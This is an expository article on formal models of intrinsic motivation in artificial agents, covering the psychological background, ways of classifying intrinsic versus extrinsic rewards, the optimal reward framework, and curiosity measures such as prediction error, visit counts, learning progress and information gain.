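# Formal models of intrinsic motivation in artificial agents

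## What it means for a machine to be motivated from within

Psychologists call motivation intrinsic when a person or an animal does something for its own sake, as people do when they play, explore or solve crosswords. Researchers in artificial intelligence have tried to give machines something comparable since the 1970s, and more steadily since the 1990s. They define a quantity, such as the rate at which a robot's predictions improve, and build the robot to seek more of it whether or not anyone has set it a task. Their aim is partly practical. *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* (Barto, 2012) argues that an agent that has already practised a broad set of skills can combine them when it meets a new problem, instead of starting from nothing. It is harder to say whether such an agent is motivated in anything like the psychologist's sense, or only follows a formula that rewards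 novelty or control.

Oudeyer, Kaplan and colleagues (2004), in *The Playground Experiment*, put a Sony AIBO, a robot dog, on a baby's playmat with one toy it could bite and another it could bash. The dog could turn its head, strike with a leg, and crouch and bite. Its sensors registered whether an object was in view, whether something was in its mouth, and whether something was swinging in front of it. It had no assigned task and no built-in knowledge that biting works only when aimed at an object. It learned to predict what its sensors would read after each action. At every step it compared several possible actions and took the one it expected to improve its predictions most, except that about one time in five it acted at random. It started with situations that were easy to learn, then moved to harder ones, and avoided those with nothing to learn.

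An onlooker would probably say that the dog wants to find out what the toys do. What would make that true?

Whether a machine is motivated from within depends partly on its behaviour. Barto and Şimşek, in *Intrinsic Motivation For Reinforcement Learning Systems*, hold that an agent has to "want" to bring an event about and that its behaviour has to show this. They contrast this with a "pseudo reward", a number that trains a single skill in the background but does not motivate the agent, because it has no direct influence on what the agent does.

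A motivated agent must also have an internal state that helps explain its behaviour. Barto describes a 1971 experiment in which Mollenauer trained hungry rats to run down an alley for food, then tested some of them when they were full. Those rats slowed down at once, before they could learn that food is worth less on a full stomach. The alley and the training were the same, so the explanation must include the animal's state. But a clockwork toy has internal states too, and Barto follows McFarland and Bösser in arguing that it is useful to talk of motives only when the agent weighs alternatives. The robot dog does this, but so does a chess program, and few people would say that a chess program is motivated from within.

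### The reinforcement learning loop

Most of the models treat motivation as a problem in reinforcement learning, which means learning by trial which actions bring the most reward over time. Time runs in steps. At each step the agent observes a state (the situation it is in) and chooses an action. The action changes the state, and a number arrives, the reward. The rule that assigns this number is the reward function. The agent's own rule for choosing an action in each state is its policy, and learning consists in changing the policy so that the total reward goes up. Most versions also multiply a reward by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, for each step of delay. The agent then tries to maximise the expected size of

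r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

and the value of a state or an action is the total that the agent can expect from it.

Suppose a robot stands in a hall. If it nudges a ball, it gets a reward of 1 and the trial ends. If it walks to a shelf, it gets 0, but it can then open a box there for a reward of 3. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, walking is worth 0 + 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, so the best policy is to walk. With γ = 0.3, walking is worth only 0.9, so it is better to nudge the ball.

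The robot has to discover these values. Suppose all its estimates start at 0 and γ stays at 0.9. Each time the robot takes an action, it moves its estimate for that action halfway towards the sum of the reward it received and 0.9 times the best estimate for the state it reached. On the first trip to the shelf, the estimate for walking stays at 0 because the estimate for the shelf is still 0, but opening the box raises the estimate for opening to 1.5. The estimate for walking rises to 0.675 on the second trip and to 1.35 on the third, which is more than the reward the ball ever gives. However, a robot that tried the ball first, and then always took the action with the highest estimate, would never make the first trip. Some push towards untried actions is therefore useful even to an agent with an ordinary task. Barto counts one such push, the "exploration bonus" that Sutton introduced in 1991,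 as an early form of intrinsic reward.

The reward in the loop can be for anything. Replacing the 3 for opening the box with a score for improved predictions leaves the arithmetic unchanged. Barto makes this the starting point of the approach: the learning process works the same way whether a reward is extrinsic (for a specified result, such as food, points or a finished task) or intrinsic. This is convenient for the engineer, but it also raises the suspicion that curiosity in these models is only one more number to collect.

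A utility function, like a reward function, assigns numbers to outcomes, but its numbers represent preferences the agent already has. The agent prefers the option with the higher expected utility. If a ball has utility 10, a block 4 and nothing 0, the agent prefers a fair coin toss between the ball and nothing (expected utility 5) to the block for certain. In reinforcement learning, the designer usually supplies the rewards, and preferences between courses of action follow from them. Barto notes that because the standard theory takes the reward signal as given, it leaves out utility theory and many of the issues that would come under motivation in an animal.

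### Information as a quantity to pursue

Many intrinsic rewards are amounts of information. Entropy measures, in bits, how uncertain an outcome is. If the possible outcomes have probabilities p, the entropy H is the sum of −p log₂ p over all of them. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. If the coin lands heads nine times in ten, the entropy is about 0.47 bits, and if it has two heads, the entropy is zero because the outcome is certain.

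Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

where H(X | Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, once Y is known. Suppose a friend watches a fair coin land and reports the result, but gets it wrong one time in ten, whichever side came up. Before the report the uncertainty is 1 bit, afterwards it is 0.47, and so the report carries 0.53 bits about the coin. The same measure can express influence. If a robot lays a coin down heads up or tails up, equally often, and then looks at it, its action carries 1 bit into what it sees. If somebody tosses the coin before the robot looks, the action carries 0 bits, although the robot has moved in just the same way.

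### What the models borrow from psychology

Clark Hull, writing in the 1940s, proposed a simpler theory that conflicted with the idea that knowledge or influence could motivate an animal. He traced behaviour to drives, and drives to bodily needs. *A History of Human Motivation Theories* (Ryan, Bradshaw and Deci, 2019) lists four of these needs: food, water, sex and the avoidance of pain. An unmet need raises a drive, and behaviour that lowers the drive becomes more likely next time. A neutral sight or sound can become rewarding only through repeated pairing with something that reduces a drive. Barto finds this scheme still common in artificial agents. The designer has the agent monitor its power level or temperature and rewards it for reducing a deficit.

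The theory could not easily explain some of the things animals did. Rats crossed an electrified grid to reach an unfamiliar maze. In 1950, Harry Harlow reported that rhesus monkeys worked for hours on mechanical puzzles without food or any other reward. According to Ryan and colleagues, the title of his report contains the first scientific use of "intrinsic motivation".

Hull's defenders suggested that exploring might appeal to animals because it had led to food in the past. But young animals explore very soon after birth, when they have had little time to learn that association, and an appeal learned this way fades unless the food keeps turning up, whereas the appeal of exploring persisted. Hull's defenders also suggested that novelty might make animals anxious and that exploring relieves the anxiety. Ryan and colleagues reply that the obvious response to a frightening novelty is to stay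 away from it, and that frightened animals generally explore less. Other researchers simply added exploration or manipulation to the list of drives.

In *Motivation reconsidered*, White (1959) argued that this last move would stretch the concept of a drive beyond recognition. As Barto summarises the argument, exploration doesn't arise from a bodily deficit or end with an act like eating, and an exploring animal seems to seek stimulation, whereas a hungry one seeks to relieve its hunger. White grouped exploration, manipulation and play under competence, by which he meant effective interaction with the environment. He called the corresponding motive "effectance" and said it fills "the spare waking time between episodes of homeostatic crisis". The robot dog on its playmat is close to a literal model of this.

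The definition that most researchers on artificial agents quote came later, in Ryan and Deci's *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivations* (2000), which defines intrinsic motivation as doing an activity "for its inherent satisfactions rather than for some separable consequence". Their self-determination theory ties those satisfactions to three innate psychological needs: competence (to feel effective), autonomy (to act willingly, from choice) and relatedness (to belong with others). White used "autonomy" for the extent to which an organism controls its environment, and roboticists often use it for operation without human guidance. A robot could have a high degree of both and still lack autonomy in Ryan and Deci's sense.

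Psychologists often measure intrinsic motivation by free choice. The experimenter announces that the task is over, leaves the person alone with it and some other diversions, and times how long the person spends on it. (Such experiments also suggested that pay can undermine interest.) The robot dog would pass this test easily. But a person's time on the task is evidence of a reason the experimenter cannot see, whereas Oudeyer and colleagues wrote the dog's reason themselves. Timing the dog cannot settle whether anything in it deserves to be called satisfaction, which remains in doubt.

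### Three claims in one phrase

Calling a machine "motivated from within" can mean that it computes its reward signal internally, that it pursues an activity for its own sake, or that the motive is its own. A model can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others.

The easiest condition to meet is that the reward signal is computed inside the agent. The usual diagram of reinforcement learning puts the "critic" that supplies the reward in the agent's environment, which makes every reward look external. Barto and Şimşek redraw the diagram so that the learner and the critic are both components of the same animal or robot, since even a pat on the back has to pass through the senses before it can act as a reward. They accept that this makes all reward intrinsic, but the word then no longer distinguishes curiosity from the need to recharge a low battery.

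Oudeyer and Kaplan, in *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, warn that "intrinsic is not a synonym of internal". They imagine a child who does homework thoroughly. If the child fears punishment from their parents, the motive is external and extrinsic. If the child thinks the work will lead to a dream job, the motive is internal but still extrinsic, because the work is a means to something else. The child is intrinsically motivated only if they enjoy the maths problem as if it were a video game.

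In *COOL*, Huber, Hammele and Pirk (2026) describe a robot whose curiosity signal comes from inside it but whose exploration serves another purpose. They let a four-legged Spot robot roam a kitchen and three offices for 4.5 hours, with breaks for charging. A "curiosity agent", built on a model that processes both images and text, decided when the robot should stay and when it should move on. It scored rooms by how often things happened there, how long ago the last change was, and how old or sparse the robot's observations had become. Huber and colleagues explicitly tie this curiosity to the later job of working out who owns which object, so that the robot can respond to a request such as "Find my backpack".

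Sripada, in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, describes the reward function as establishing what an agent seeks for its own sake. By that standard, a backgammon program that gets 1 for a win and 0 for a loss seeks winning for its own sake, so the phrase does not distinguish the program from a curious agent. They can still be distinguished by what they are rewarded for. The program is rewarded for a specified result, whereas the curious agent is rewarded for the activity itself or its effect on the agent's knowledge and abilities. This seems the right distinction, but it needs defending, and Barto concedes that it is hard to make formally.

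Ryan and Deci's work on people shows that experiencing a motive as one's own is different from the motive being internal or intrinsic. Some people act to avoid guilt or to protect their pride. Although the pressure arises inside them, they do not experience the action as fully theirs. A student who works because she believes the work is valuable for her chosen career does endorse the motive as her own, but it is not intrinsic because she is after an outcome separate from the work itself.

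The obvious worry about calling a machine motivated from within is that somebody else chose its motive. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Chentanez, Barto and Singh, 2004) describes a simulated playroom where an agent gets reward from changes in light and sound that it failed to predict. The agent practises causing these changes, and as its predictions improve, the reward shrinks until it "gets bored" and moves on. But its designers had decided in advance that light and sound were what counted as interesting. Sripada argues that every reinforcement learning agent is in this position, because a designer or biology must supply its reward function, and the learning guided by that function cannot revise it. On this view, an agent rewarded for cheese but not for grapes may pick grapes by accident or in ignorance, but never knowingly and competently.

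Sripada's conclusion is about moral responsibility, and it extends to human beings if they too are reinforcement learners. This is a reason to hesitate before dismissing the robot dog's motive just because engineers wrote it, since no child chose to be curious either. Whether a motive is an agent's own probably depends on more than who wrote the reward function.

Someone who builds such an agent encounters the three claims roughly in order. The builder first decides which rewards count as intrinsic, and then which quantity the agent should compute and pursue: its learning, its control, its survival, or its success at goals it sets for itself. The next steps are to weigh this motive against external rewards and effort, and to check whether the agent's preferences are coherent and whether it acts from the motive its designers attribute to it. The builder can ask whose motive it is only after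 these steps have established a definite motive.

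## Decide which rewards count as intrinsic

Engineers call rewards "intrinsic" for different reasons, and the label can affect what they build. In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a language model earns one reward for a correct answer and another for putting its reasoning and answer inside the right tags. The paper calls the formatting reward intrinsic, although using tags correctly doesn't seem to involve anything like play or curiosity. It calls the correctness reward extrinsic and applies the discount factor only to that reward.

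### Where the signal comes from

The paper uses this label because the environment supplies extrinsic reward, whereas the learner assigns intrinsic reward to its own experience, usually to learn or explore faster. A survey, *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), also describes extrinsic reward as coming from outside sources, but adds that it relates directly to the task.

The location of a reward signal is a poor guide to whether the reward is intrinsic, because every reward signal arises inside the animal or robot, as in Barto and Şimşek's redrawn diagram. Its trigger doesn't help either. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning: An Evolutionary Perspective*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010) distinguish an external environment, outside the learner's body, from an internal one, inside it, and point out that intrinsic and extrinsic rewards each depend on both environments.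 For example, Harlow's monkeys needed a puzzle in front of them to get the intrinsic reward of solving it, and the extrinsic reward of food depends on how hungry the animal is.

*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) defines intrinsic rewards more carefully, as those an agent can compute from what it observes during its lifetime, without access to hidden properties of the environment. This test is useful to engineers because it excludes rewards that would be useless on a real robot, such as one computed from a hidden key's position in the simulator's memory. A reward for a full battery passes because the robot can read its own gauge. By this test, any reward that an agent can compute unaided is intrinsic, including relief from hunger.

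### Built in or learned

Psychologists call a reward primary if it is rewarding without learning, and secondary if it becomes rewarding by association with a primary one, as the sights and sounds in Hull's theory do. In reinforcement learning, value estimates serve as secondary rewards.

The evidence from young animals that counted against Hull's defenders also counts against treating curiosity as secondary in this sense, though doing so would make the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic rewards easy to program. Singh and colleagues therefore treat intrinsic rewards as primary, so novelty and food are both primary rewards. Baldassarre (2019), in *Intrinsic Motivations and Open-ended Learning*, agrees that whether a reward is primary or secondary is irrelevant to whether it is intrinsic or extrinsic.

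Some things that a builder might label intrinsic rewards do not qualify. A backgammon program can learn to value an early move that prepares a much later advance, but that value is only a prediction of winning. Shaping rewards, which are bonuses that engineers add to speed up learning without changing the best policy, do not qualify either. Singh and colleagues cite a proof that adding one is equivalent to starting the value estimates at something other than zero. Its effect gradually disappears with experience, whereas an animal's intrinsic rewards are as persistent as its hunger.

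### Comparing information whatever it means

Oudeyer and Kaplan decide whether a reward is intrinsic by looking at its content. They start from the psychologist Daniel Berlyne, who in the 1960s grouped novelty, surprise, complexity and ambiguity as "collative" properties because each depends on comparing pieces of information. Oudeyer and Kaplan define a situation as intrinsically motivating if its interest depends primarily on such comparisons, "independently of their semantics", meaning regardless of what the information is about. They prefer this to defining intrinsic motivation as doing something "for its own sake", which they think can become circular.

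If an engineer swaps the wires from a robot's thermometer and microphone, a reward for surprising readings needs no revision, but a reward for staying warm now rewards noise instead. The warmth reward is extrinsic by this criterion because it depends on what the reading means, even though the robot computes it internally.

Designers can still introduce some meaning through their choice of sensors. Oudeyer and Kaplan let the reward use a subset of the robot's channels, and Chentanez, Barto and Singh singled out light and sound in their simulated playroom. The criterion also admits motives that few people would associate with curiosity. Oudeyer and Kaplan count a reward for highly predictable situations as intrinsic, although a robot that seeks the familiar will typically not explore.

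Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2022), in *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, adopt the definition and add that an extrinsic reward, by contrast, comes from a fixed function that does not depend on the agent's earlier experience of the environment. This distinction suits curiosity, which fades as the agent learns, better than it suits empowerment, which measures how much control an agent's actions can give it over what it will observe. Belikov points out that empowerment is a property of the state, the environment's workings and the available actions, whatever policy the agent follows. In an unchanging world a given state always has the same empowerment, so the distinction would make empowerment extrinsic, although Oudeyer and Kaplan list it as intrinsic.

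Oudeyer and Kaplan's typology sorts intrinsic rewards by what the agent compares. A knowledge-based reward compares what the agent expected with what it then senses. A competence-based reward compares a goal the agent set for itself with the result it achieved. These can lead to very different behaviour, since an agent may be good at predicting events that it cannot bring about. Oudeyer and Kaplan also include "morphological" rewards, which compare several readings taken at the same moment. For instance, a robot might get a reward when many of its sensors vary together. Such a reward stays fixed, whereas rewards based on knowledge or competence usually change as the agent learns.

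Oudeyer and Kaplan classify empowerment as a knowledge-based motivation. Baldassarre puts it in a residual class of "other" intrinsic motivations because it doesn't measure anything the agent has learned. Baldassarre also separates novelty from failed prediction, which researchers often confuse. For example, a familiar cup in an unexpected place violates the agent's prediction, but the cup isn't novel.

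Baldassarre classifies motivations by their function. Extrinsic motivations serve to acquire material resources or, in a robot, to accomplish the user's goals, and they are useful immediately. Intrinsic motivations serve to acquire knowledge and skills that become useful later. The two often differ in timing too. Hunger returns some time after a meal, but interest in a particular fact does not return once the agent has learned it, unless the agent forgets it. This difference could help an observer tell the two apart without reading the agent's code.

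### The optimal reward framework

Singh and colleagues approach the matter from the other end. They ask which reward function would serve an agent best over its life, and then look at what kinds of reward it contains. Their optimal reward framework has five parts:

1. An agent A, with its learning method and all its settings fixed except the reward function.
2. A space R of reward functions that this agent could use. Each assigns a number to features of what the agent has observed and done.
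3. A distribution P of environments in which the agent might have to live.
4. A history h, the record of one lifetime. It depends on the environment e, on the reward function r, and on chance.
5. A fitness function F, which gives each complete history a score. The agent never has to see this score.

The optimal reward function is the one with the highest expected fitness:

r* = arg max over r ∈ R of 𝔼[F(h)], where e ∼ P and h ∼ ⟨A(r), e⟩

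The last expression means that h is a life that agent A leads in e using reward r. Suppose there are two equally likely rooms, and fitness is the number of meals eaten. With one reward function, the agent eats 10 meals in the first room and 30 in the second, an average of 20. With another, it eats 24 and 22, an average of 23. The second reward function is better, even if it gives less reward for eating.

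The space R must include the fitness-based reward, which the agent receives for whatever counts as fitness, so the optimal reward cannot do worse than it. The optimal reward can do better because agents have short lives and limited knowledge. Singh and colleagues quote two economists, Samuelson and Swinkels, who argue that a creature with a full understanding of the world would do best to value only its number of descendants, and that valuing intermediate things such as eating helps a creature without that understanding.

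### Boxes and worms

In the first experiment, an agent lived on a 6 by 6 grid divided into four rooms by barriers with gaps. Two boxes stayed in two of the four corners for the agent's whole life. A closed box contained food. When the agent opened it, the box was half-open for one step, and the agent could eat only during that step, because the food then escaped. An open box had a one in ten chance of closing at each step. Each meal added 1 to fitness and left the agent satiated for one step.

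The agent learned values by trial and error. Its reward could depend on whether it was hungry and the state of the two boxes, but not on its location. Singh and colleagues tried about 54,000 reward functions of this kind. In one condition, agents lived for 10,000 steps and closed boxes always contained food. In the other, they lived for 20,000 steps and food appeared only in the second half, so nothing they did in the first half could raise their fitness directly.

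| Situation | Best reward, food throughout | Fitness-based reward, food throughout | Best reward, food in second half | Fitness-based reward, food in second half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satiated, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Satiated, one open | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, one half-open, one open | 0.2 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one half-open, one closed | 0.1 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
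| Hungry, both open | −0.01 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one open, one closed | −0.05 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both closed | −0.02 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

When food was available throughout the agent's life, the best reward function gave a hungry agent 0.1 or 0.2 for having a box half-open, even before it had eaten anything. When food appeared only later, the best function gave −0.05 on most hungry steps but −0.01 when a box was half-open. That difference was enough to make the agent open boxes during the period without food, so it had already learned the way to both when food appeared. The fitness-based reward function gave the same negative reward on every hungry step, so the agent had no particular reason to open a box that had never held food.

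The best reward function also gave more reward for eating when both boxes were open. An open box takes ten steps to close on average, which is longer than the average trip to the other box, so running back and forth is usually the better strategy. Agents with the fitness-based reward mostly waited beside one box. Some reward functions kept both boxes open even more often than the best one did, but their agents didn't take the time to eat.

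Some of the useful exploration came from penalizing hunger rather than from rewarding play. Value estimates started near zero, and the best fitness-based reward was slightly negative whenever the agent was hungry. The estimates for actions it had tried therefore fell below those for untried actions, which led it to try new ones. Singh and colleagues think this is why a fitness-based reward that gave exactly zero for hunger performed much worse.

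The second experiment made reward depend on the agent's memory. A simulated bird searched three short corridors for a worm at the far end of one of them. When it ate the worm, another appeared in a different corridor, and the bird could not see it until it was on the same square. The bird planned its moves with a learned model that wrongly assumed it could see everything relevant. The best reward function was

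0.147 × (1 if satiated, otherwise 0) + 0.989 × (1 − 1/c)

where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation. An action repeated after one step earns no bonus, and one repeated after ten steps earns nine-tenths of the full bonus. Over 10,000 steps, birds with this reward ate 409 worms on average. Birds that moved at random ate 61, and those with reward only for eating ate about one. They got stuck, because the model predicted food where they had found it before.

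Here the exploration bonus made up for a model that stayed inadequate throughout, so it didn't prepare the bird for later life. The bonus also returned after each visit, much as hunger does after a meal, so Baldassarre's timing test wouldn't classify it as intrinsic. However, Baldassarre counts some similar measures of novelty among the "other" intrinsic motivations.

Both experiments tested reward functions on the same family of environments used in the search. Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, tried a harder test in small simulated rooms with keys, doors and boxes. The agents received a task reward plus a second reward for four events: seeing a new view, picking up an object, dropping it, and working a door or a box. Each event relieved a "need" that could grow back, like Hull's drives. Twelve numbers set how much each need counted, how far an event relieved it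 and how fast it returned. The reward function that Metoyer selected from an evolutionary search rewarded the first pickup, first drop and first use of a door or box in each episode, and only the need for new views grew back.

On a task outside the search, this reward beat both the task reward alone and a novelty bonus. But agents using it solved the task in only 4 of 20 training runs, while agents with a reward designed by hand around that task's key and locked door solved it in all 20. Metoyer then retrained agents on one of the original tasks, adding an action that relieved every need at once without penalty. Their average success rate over training fell from 0.83 to 0.14, below that of agents with the task reward alone. A reward function is optimal only for the environments in the search, and it can fail when a new environment contains a shortcut that those lacked.

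### A matter of degree?

Singh and colleagues conclude that no feature sharply separates intrinsic from extrinsic reward. Rewarded behaviours contribute to evolutionary success, some more directly than others, and people call them intrinsic when the connection is distant. Even sex, they note, only predicts reproductive success. Barto compares the distinction to the one between basic and applied research, which seems clear in general but is hard to apply to a particular piece of laboratory work.

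The experiments support part of this. A single search produced rewards for eating and rewards for play, so the two need not have different origins, but rewards with the same origin can still differ in kind. By Oudeyer and Kaplan's criterion, the bird's bonus for neglected actions is intrinsic and its reward for eating is not. The reward for opening a box is not intrinsic by this criterion either, because it depends on recognising a box, although Singh and colleagues offer it as an example of play.

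The continuum also lacks a fixed unit, and a reward's place on it depends partly on the environment. When boxes always hold food, a half-open box is one step from a meal. When food is absent for the first half of the agent's life, the same event may be thousands of steps from one. This makes the continuum awkward for a builder, who can read the formula but seldom knows every environment the agent will meet. Barto offers a plausible way to reconcile the two views. An animal's internal machinery changes little between generations, so evolution can reliably attach reward to things that depend on that machinery, such as novelty and surprise. Barto also thinks the psychologists' distinction remains adequate for most purposes.

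### Who chose the fitness function?

It is fair to object that designers made these agents play so that they would eat. In *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018) define the optimal intrinsic reward as the one that leads an agent to earn the most extrinsic reward. The extrinsic reward specifies the designer's task, so for the designer the intrinsic reward is only a means of getting that task done.

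The usual reply is that evolution did the same to animals. Curiosity presumably spread because it helped curious animals reproduce, but nobody concludes that a curious child's real goal is to have descendants. This is a good answer to the view that an outside origin makes a motive extrinsic, since every animal motive would then be extrinsic too.

The analogy with evolution is weaker in other respects. Singh and colleagues used a fixed fitness function, which evolution doesn't have. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that when agents evolve together, their behaviour affects one another's fitness, so their reward functions may never settle. Singh and colleagues also chose the space of possible rewards. They included the state of the boxes so that the search could find a reward for playing with them, and they included the bird's bonus because they expected exploration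 to help. Play "emerged" only in the sense that the search picked it from the motives they had included. Evolution also works with limited variation, but nobody chose that variation with the answer in mind. This doesn't settle whether a built-in motive can be the agent's own.

### Classifying a reward term

A builder who has a particular reward term to classify can proceed as follows.

1. Check that the term is a primary reward. If it is a learned value, or a shaping bonus that experience will erase, classify the reward behind it instead.
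2. Write down what the term pays for, and ignore where the agent computes it. If it pays for a specified result, such as a resource or a finished task, it is extrinsic.
3. Imagine giving the same agent a different task. If the term pays for an activity, or for a change in knowledge or ability, and needs no rewriting, it is intrinsic.
4. If the term names particular objects, note which environments the designer had in mind, because the answer may differ between them.

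The bird's bonus for neglected actions is clearly intrinsic because it is primary, it rewards an activity, and it would work unchanged if the bird had to look for nesting material instead of worms.

The formatting reward in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* fails at the second step, so it is extrinsic. The agent receives it for producing a specified result, tags that the answer-checking program can recognise, and an engineer who changed the checker's format would have to rewrite the reward. It may well still speed up learning.

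Classifying the reward for opening boxes requires the fourth step. The reward is for an activity, but only one involving boxes, and Singh and colleagues searched for it in worlds where boxes held food for at least part of the agent's life. If the food appears only in the second half of life, it is reasonable to call the reward intrinsic, since the agent gets nothing else from opening boxes for the first 10,000 steps. If the food is there from the start, the agent is rewarded for the last step before eating, which is closer to an early reward for the food.

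## Reward the agent for learning

To reward an agent for learning, a builder needs a number that the agent can compute at each step and that is high when the agent learns something. Researchers have proposed at least five such numbers, but some also reward the agent when it learns nothing.

Suppose an agent is in a room with three screens. At each step it looks at one of them and sees either black or white. The first screen is always black. A fair coin toss decides the colour of the second each time. The third alternates between black and white. The agent already knows how the first two screens work, but it has not yet learned the pattern on the third, so it assigns black and white equal probability on that screen.

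### Prediction error

The simplest reward is the size of the agent's mistake. If the agent's model gave probability p to what it then saw, the reward is

r = −log₂ p

which researchers call surprisal. The black screen earns the agent nothing, because p is 1. The coin has p = ½ on every look, so it earns 1 bit each time, for ever. The alternating screen also starts at 1 bit, but its reward falls to 0 as the agent learns the pattern. From then on the coin is the most rewarding thing in the room.

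*Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)* (Schmidhuber, 2010) dates the first agents with this kind of reward to 1990. Agents that predict images usually replace surprisal with the squared distance between the predicted and actual images, which behaves similarly.

### Visit counts and novelty

A builder can instead reward the agent for going where it has rarely been. If the agent has been in state s N(s) times, it gets a bonus of

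r = β / √N(s)

where β sets the size of the bonus. The square root comes from statistics, because uncertainty about what a state leads to shrinks in proportion to 1/√N.

After 100 looks at each screen, the bonus for the black screen is down to 0.10β. The coin and the alternating screen have each shown black about 50 times and white about 50 times, so the bonus for both is still about 0.14β. Counting ignores the order of the colours, so the agent has no more reason to study the pattern than the coin.

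Counting also fails when the agent hardly ever sees exactly the same image twice, as with a camera. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, get round this with a density model, a program that estimates how probable each image is. Let ρ be the probability of an image before the model trains on it, and ρ′ the probability after it has trained on it once. If the model behaved like a tally of N̂ sightings out of n̂, then ρ would equal N̂/n̂ and ρ′ would equal (N̂ + 1)/(n̂ + 1). Solving these two equations gives the "pseudo-count":

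N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

If seeing an image once more raises its estimated probability from 2% to 3%, its pseudo-count is about 2, so the image is nearly new. If the probability rises only to 2.01%, the pseudo-count is about 196. Similar earlier images also add to an image's pseudo-count, which they could not do in a table of exact counts.

### Learning progress and compression progress

In 1991 Schmidhuber began to reward agents for improvements in their predictions instead of for errors. One version tests the model on the same observation x before and after learning from it:

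r = log₂ p_new(x) − log₂ p_old(x)

Suppose each look at the alternating screen raises the probability that the agent gives to the right colour by 0.1.

| Look | Probability of the right colour | Prediction error (bits) | Learning progress (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.74 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.51 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 6 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

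The learning progress adds up to 1 bit, which is all the uncertainty the agent had about the next colour, and then stops. The agent gets no reward for watching the coin, because its model of the coin no longer changes. The robot dog on its playmat chose actions in roughly this way, and some agents use the same measure to choose which goals to practise. As with the count bonus, the same screen gives less reward when the agent sees it again, so the reward depends on the agent's history as well as its current state.

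One weakness is that the agent tests the new model on the observation it has just learned from. A model that always shifts slightly towards the latest coin toss will predict that toss better the second time, so the agent still earns a small reward for watching the coin.

Schmidhuber's later theory avoids this by testing both models on the agent's whole history h, including the latest observation. Let C be the number of bits needed to write down a model together with the corrections that turn its predictions into the exact history. The reward is the number of bits saved:

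r = C(old model, h) − C(new model, h)

Suppose the agent has looked at the alternating screen 1,000 times without noticing the pattern, and has stored 1,000 bits. If it then finds a 30-bit rule that generates the pattern, it earns a reward of 970 bits. No rule shortens the record of the coin, so the agent earns nothing from watching it. The length of the model has to count because otherwise an agent could "explain" its history by memorising it.

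The ideal version of C is the length of the shortest program that reproduces the history. Nobody can compute this exactly in general, and Schmidhuber notes that the practical systems looked only at parts of the history. He still argues that compression progress accounts for science, art, music and jokes, all of which offer a pattern the observer did not know but can learn.

The theory also needs a separate reinforcement learner, which turns these rewards into behaviour. Schmidhuber imagines red boxes that each hold a new, easily learned pattern, and blue boxes that hold only noise. A red box is no longer interesting once the agent has studied it, but the learner can still discover the useful policy of opening the next red box.

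### Information gain

An agent can also keep a list of ways the world might work, with a probability for each, and reward itself for how far an observation changes those probabilities. If θ stands for one possible world, the reward is

r = Σ p(θ | x) log₂ [p(θ | x) / p(θ)]

summed over all θ. Its expected size is the mutual information between the next observation and the truth about the world.

Suppose a fourth screen shows tosses of a coin whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. Before the first toss, the agent's uncertainty about the result is 1 bit. If it knew the bias, its uncertainty would still average 0.72 bits, because most of these coins are unpredictable to some degree. The expected information about the bias is therefore 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits from the first toss. It falls to about 0.20 bits for the second toss, and is zero for any toss of a coin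 known to be fair.

Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) prove in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* that this split holds generally for an agent that reasons by Bayes' rule. The agent's expected surprisal equals its expected information gain plus the entropy of the noise. Rewarding prediction error therefore also rewards the agent for encountering noise, which it can never learn to predict.

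| Reward | Always black | Fair coin | Alternating | What the agent must compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 0 | 1 bit a look, for ever | 1 bit, falling to 0 | One prediction per look |
| Visit count | Fades | Fades | Fades, as for the coin | A tally, or a density model before and after each image |
| Learning progress | 0 | 0 | 1 bit in total | The old and new models' predictions of the latest observation |
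| Compression progress | 0 | 0 | Bits saved on the record | The old and new models' fit to the whole history |
| Information gain | 0 | 0 | Positive until the agent is sure | A probability for every possible world, before and after |

Measures that are less affected by random outcomes, such as coin flips, usually take more computation, which explains why most of the well-known experiments used prediction error or counts.

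### The noisy TV

Researchers call the attraction of the coin screen the "noisy TV" problem, after an imagined agent that gets reward for prediction error and never leaves a television showing static. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) lists four reasons why a prediction may fail: the agent has seen too few similar cases, the outcome is random, the model lacks information or is too simple, or training has not found the best model. Only the first is a sign of novelty. The television does not have to be random, because a screen showing the digits of π would be as attractive as static to an agent that cannot compute them.

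In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents in a simulated maze of nine rooms. Agents that got a reward only at the goal never found it, but those also rewarded for prediction error typically learned to reach it every time. When the researchers added a television and an action that changed its channel at random, the curious agents learned drastically more slowly, although some reached the goal consistently after enough training.

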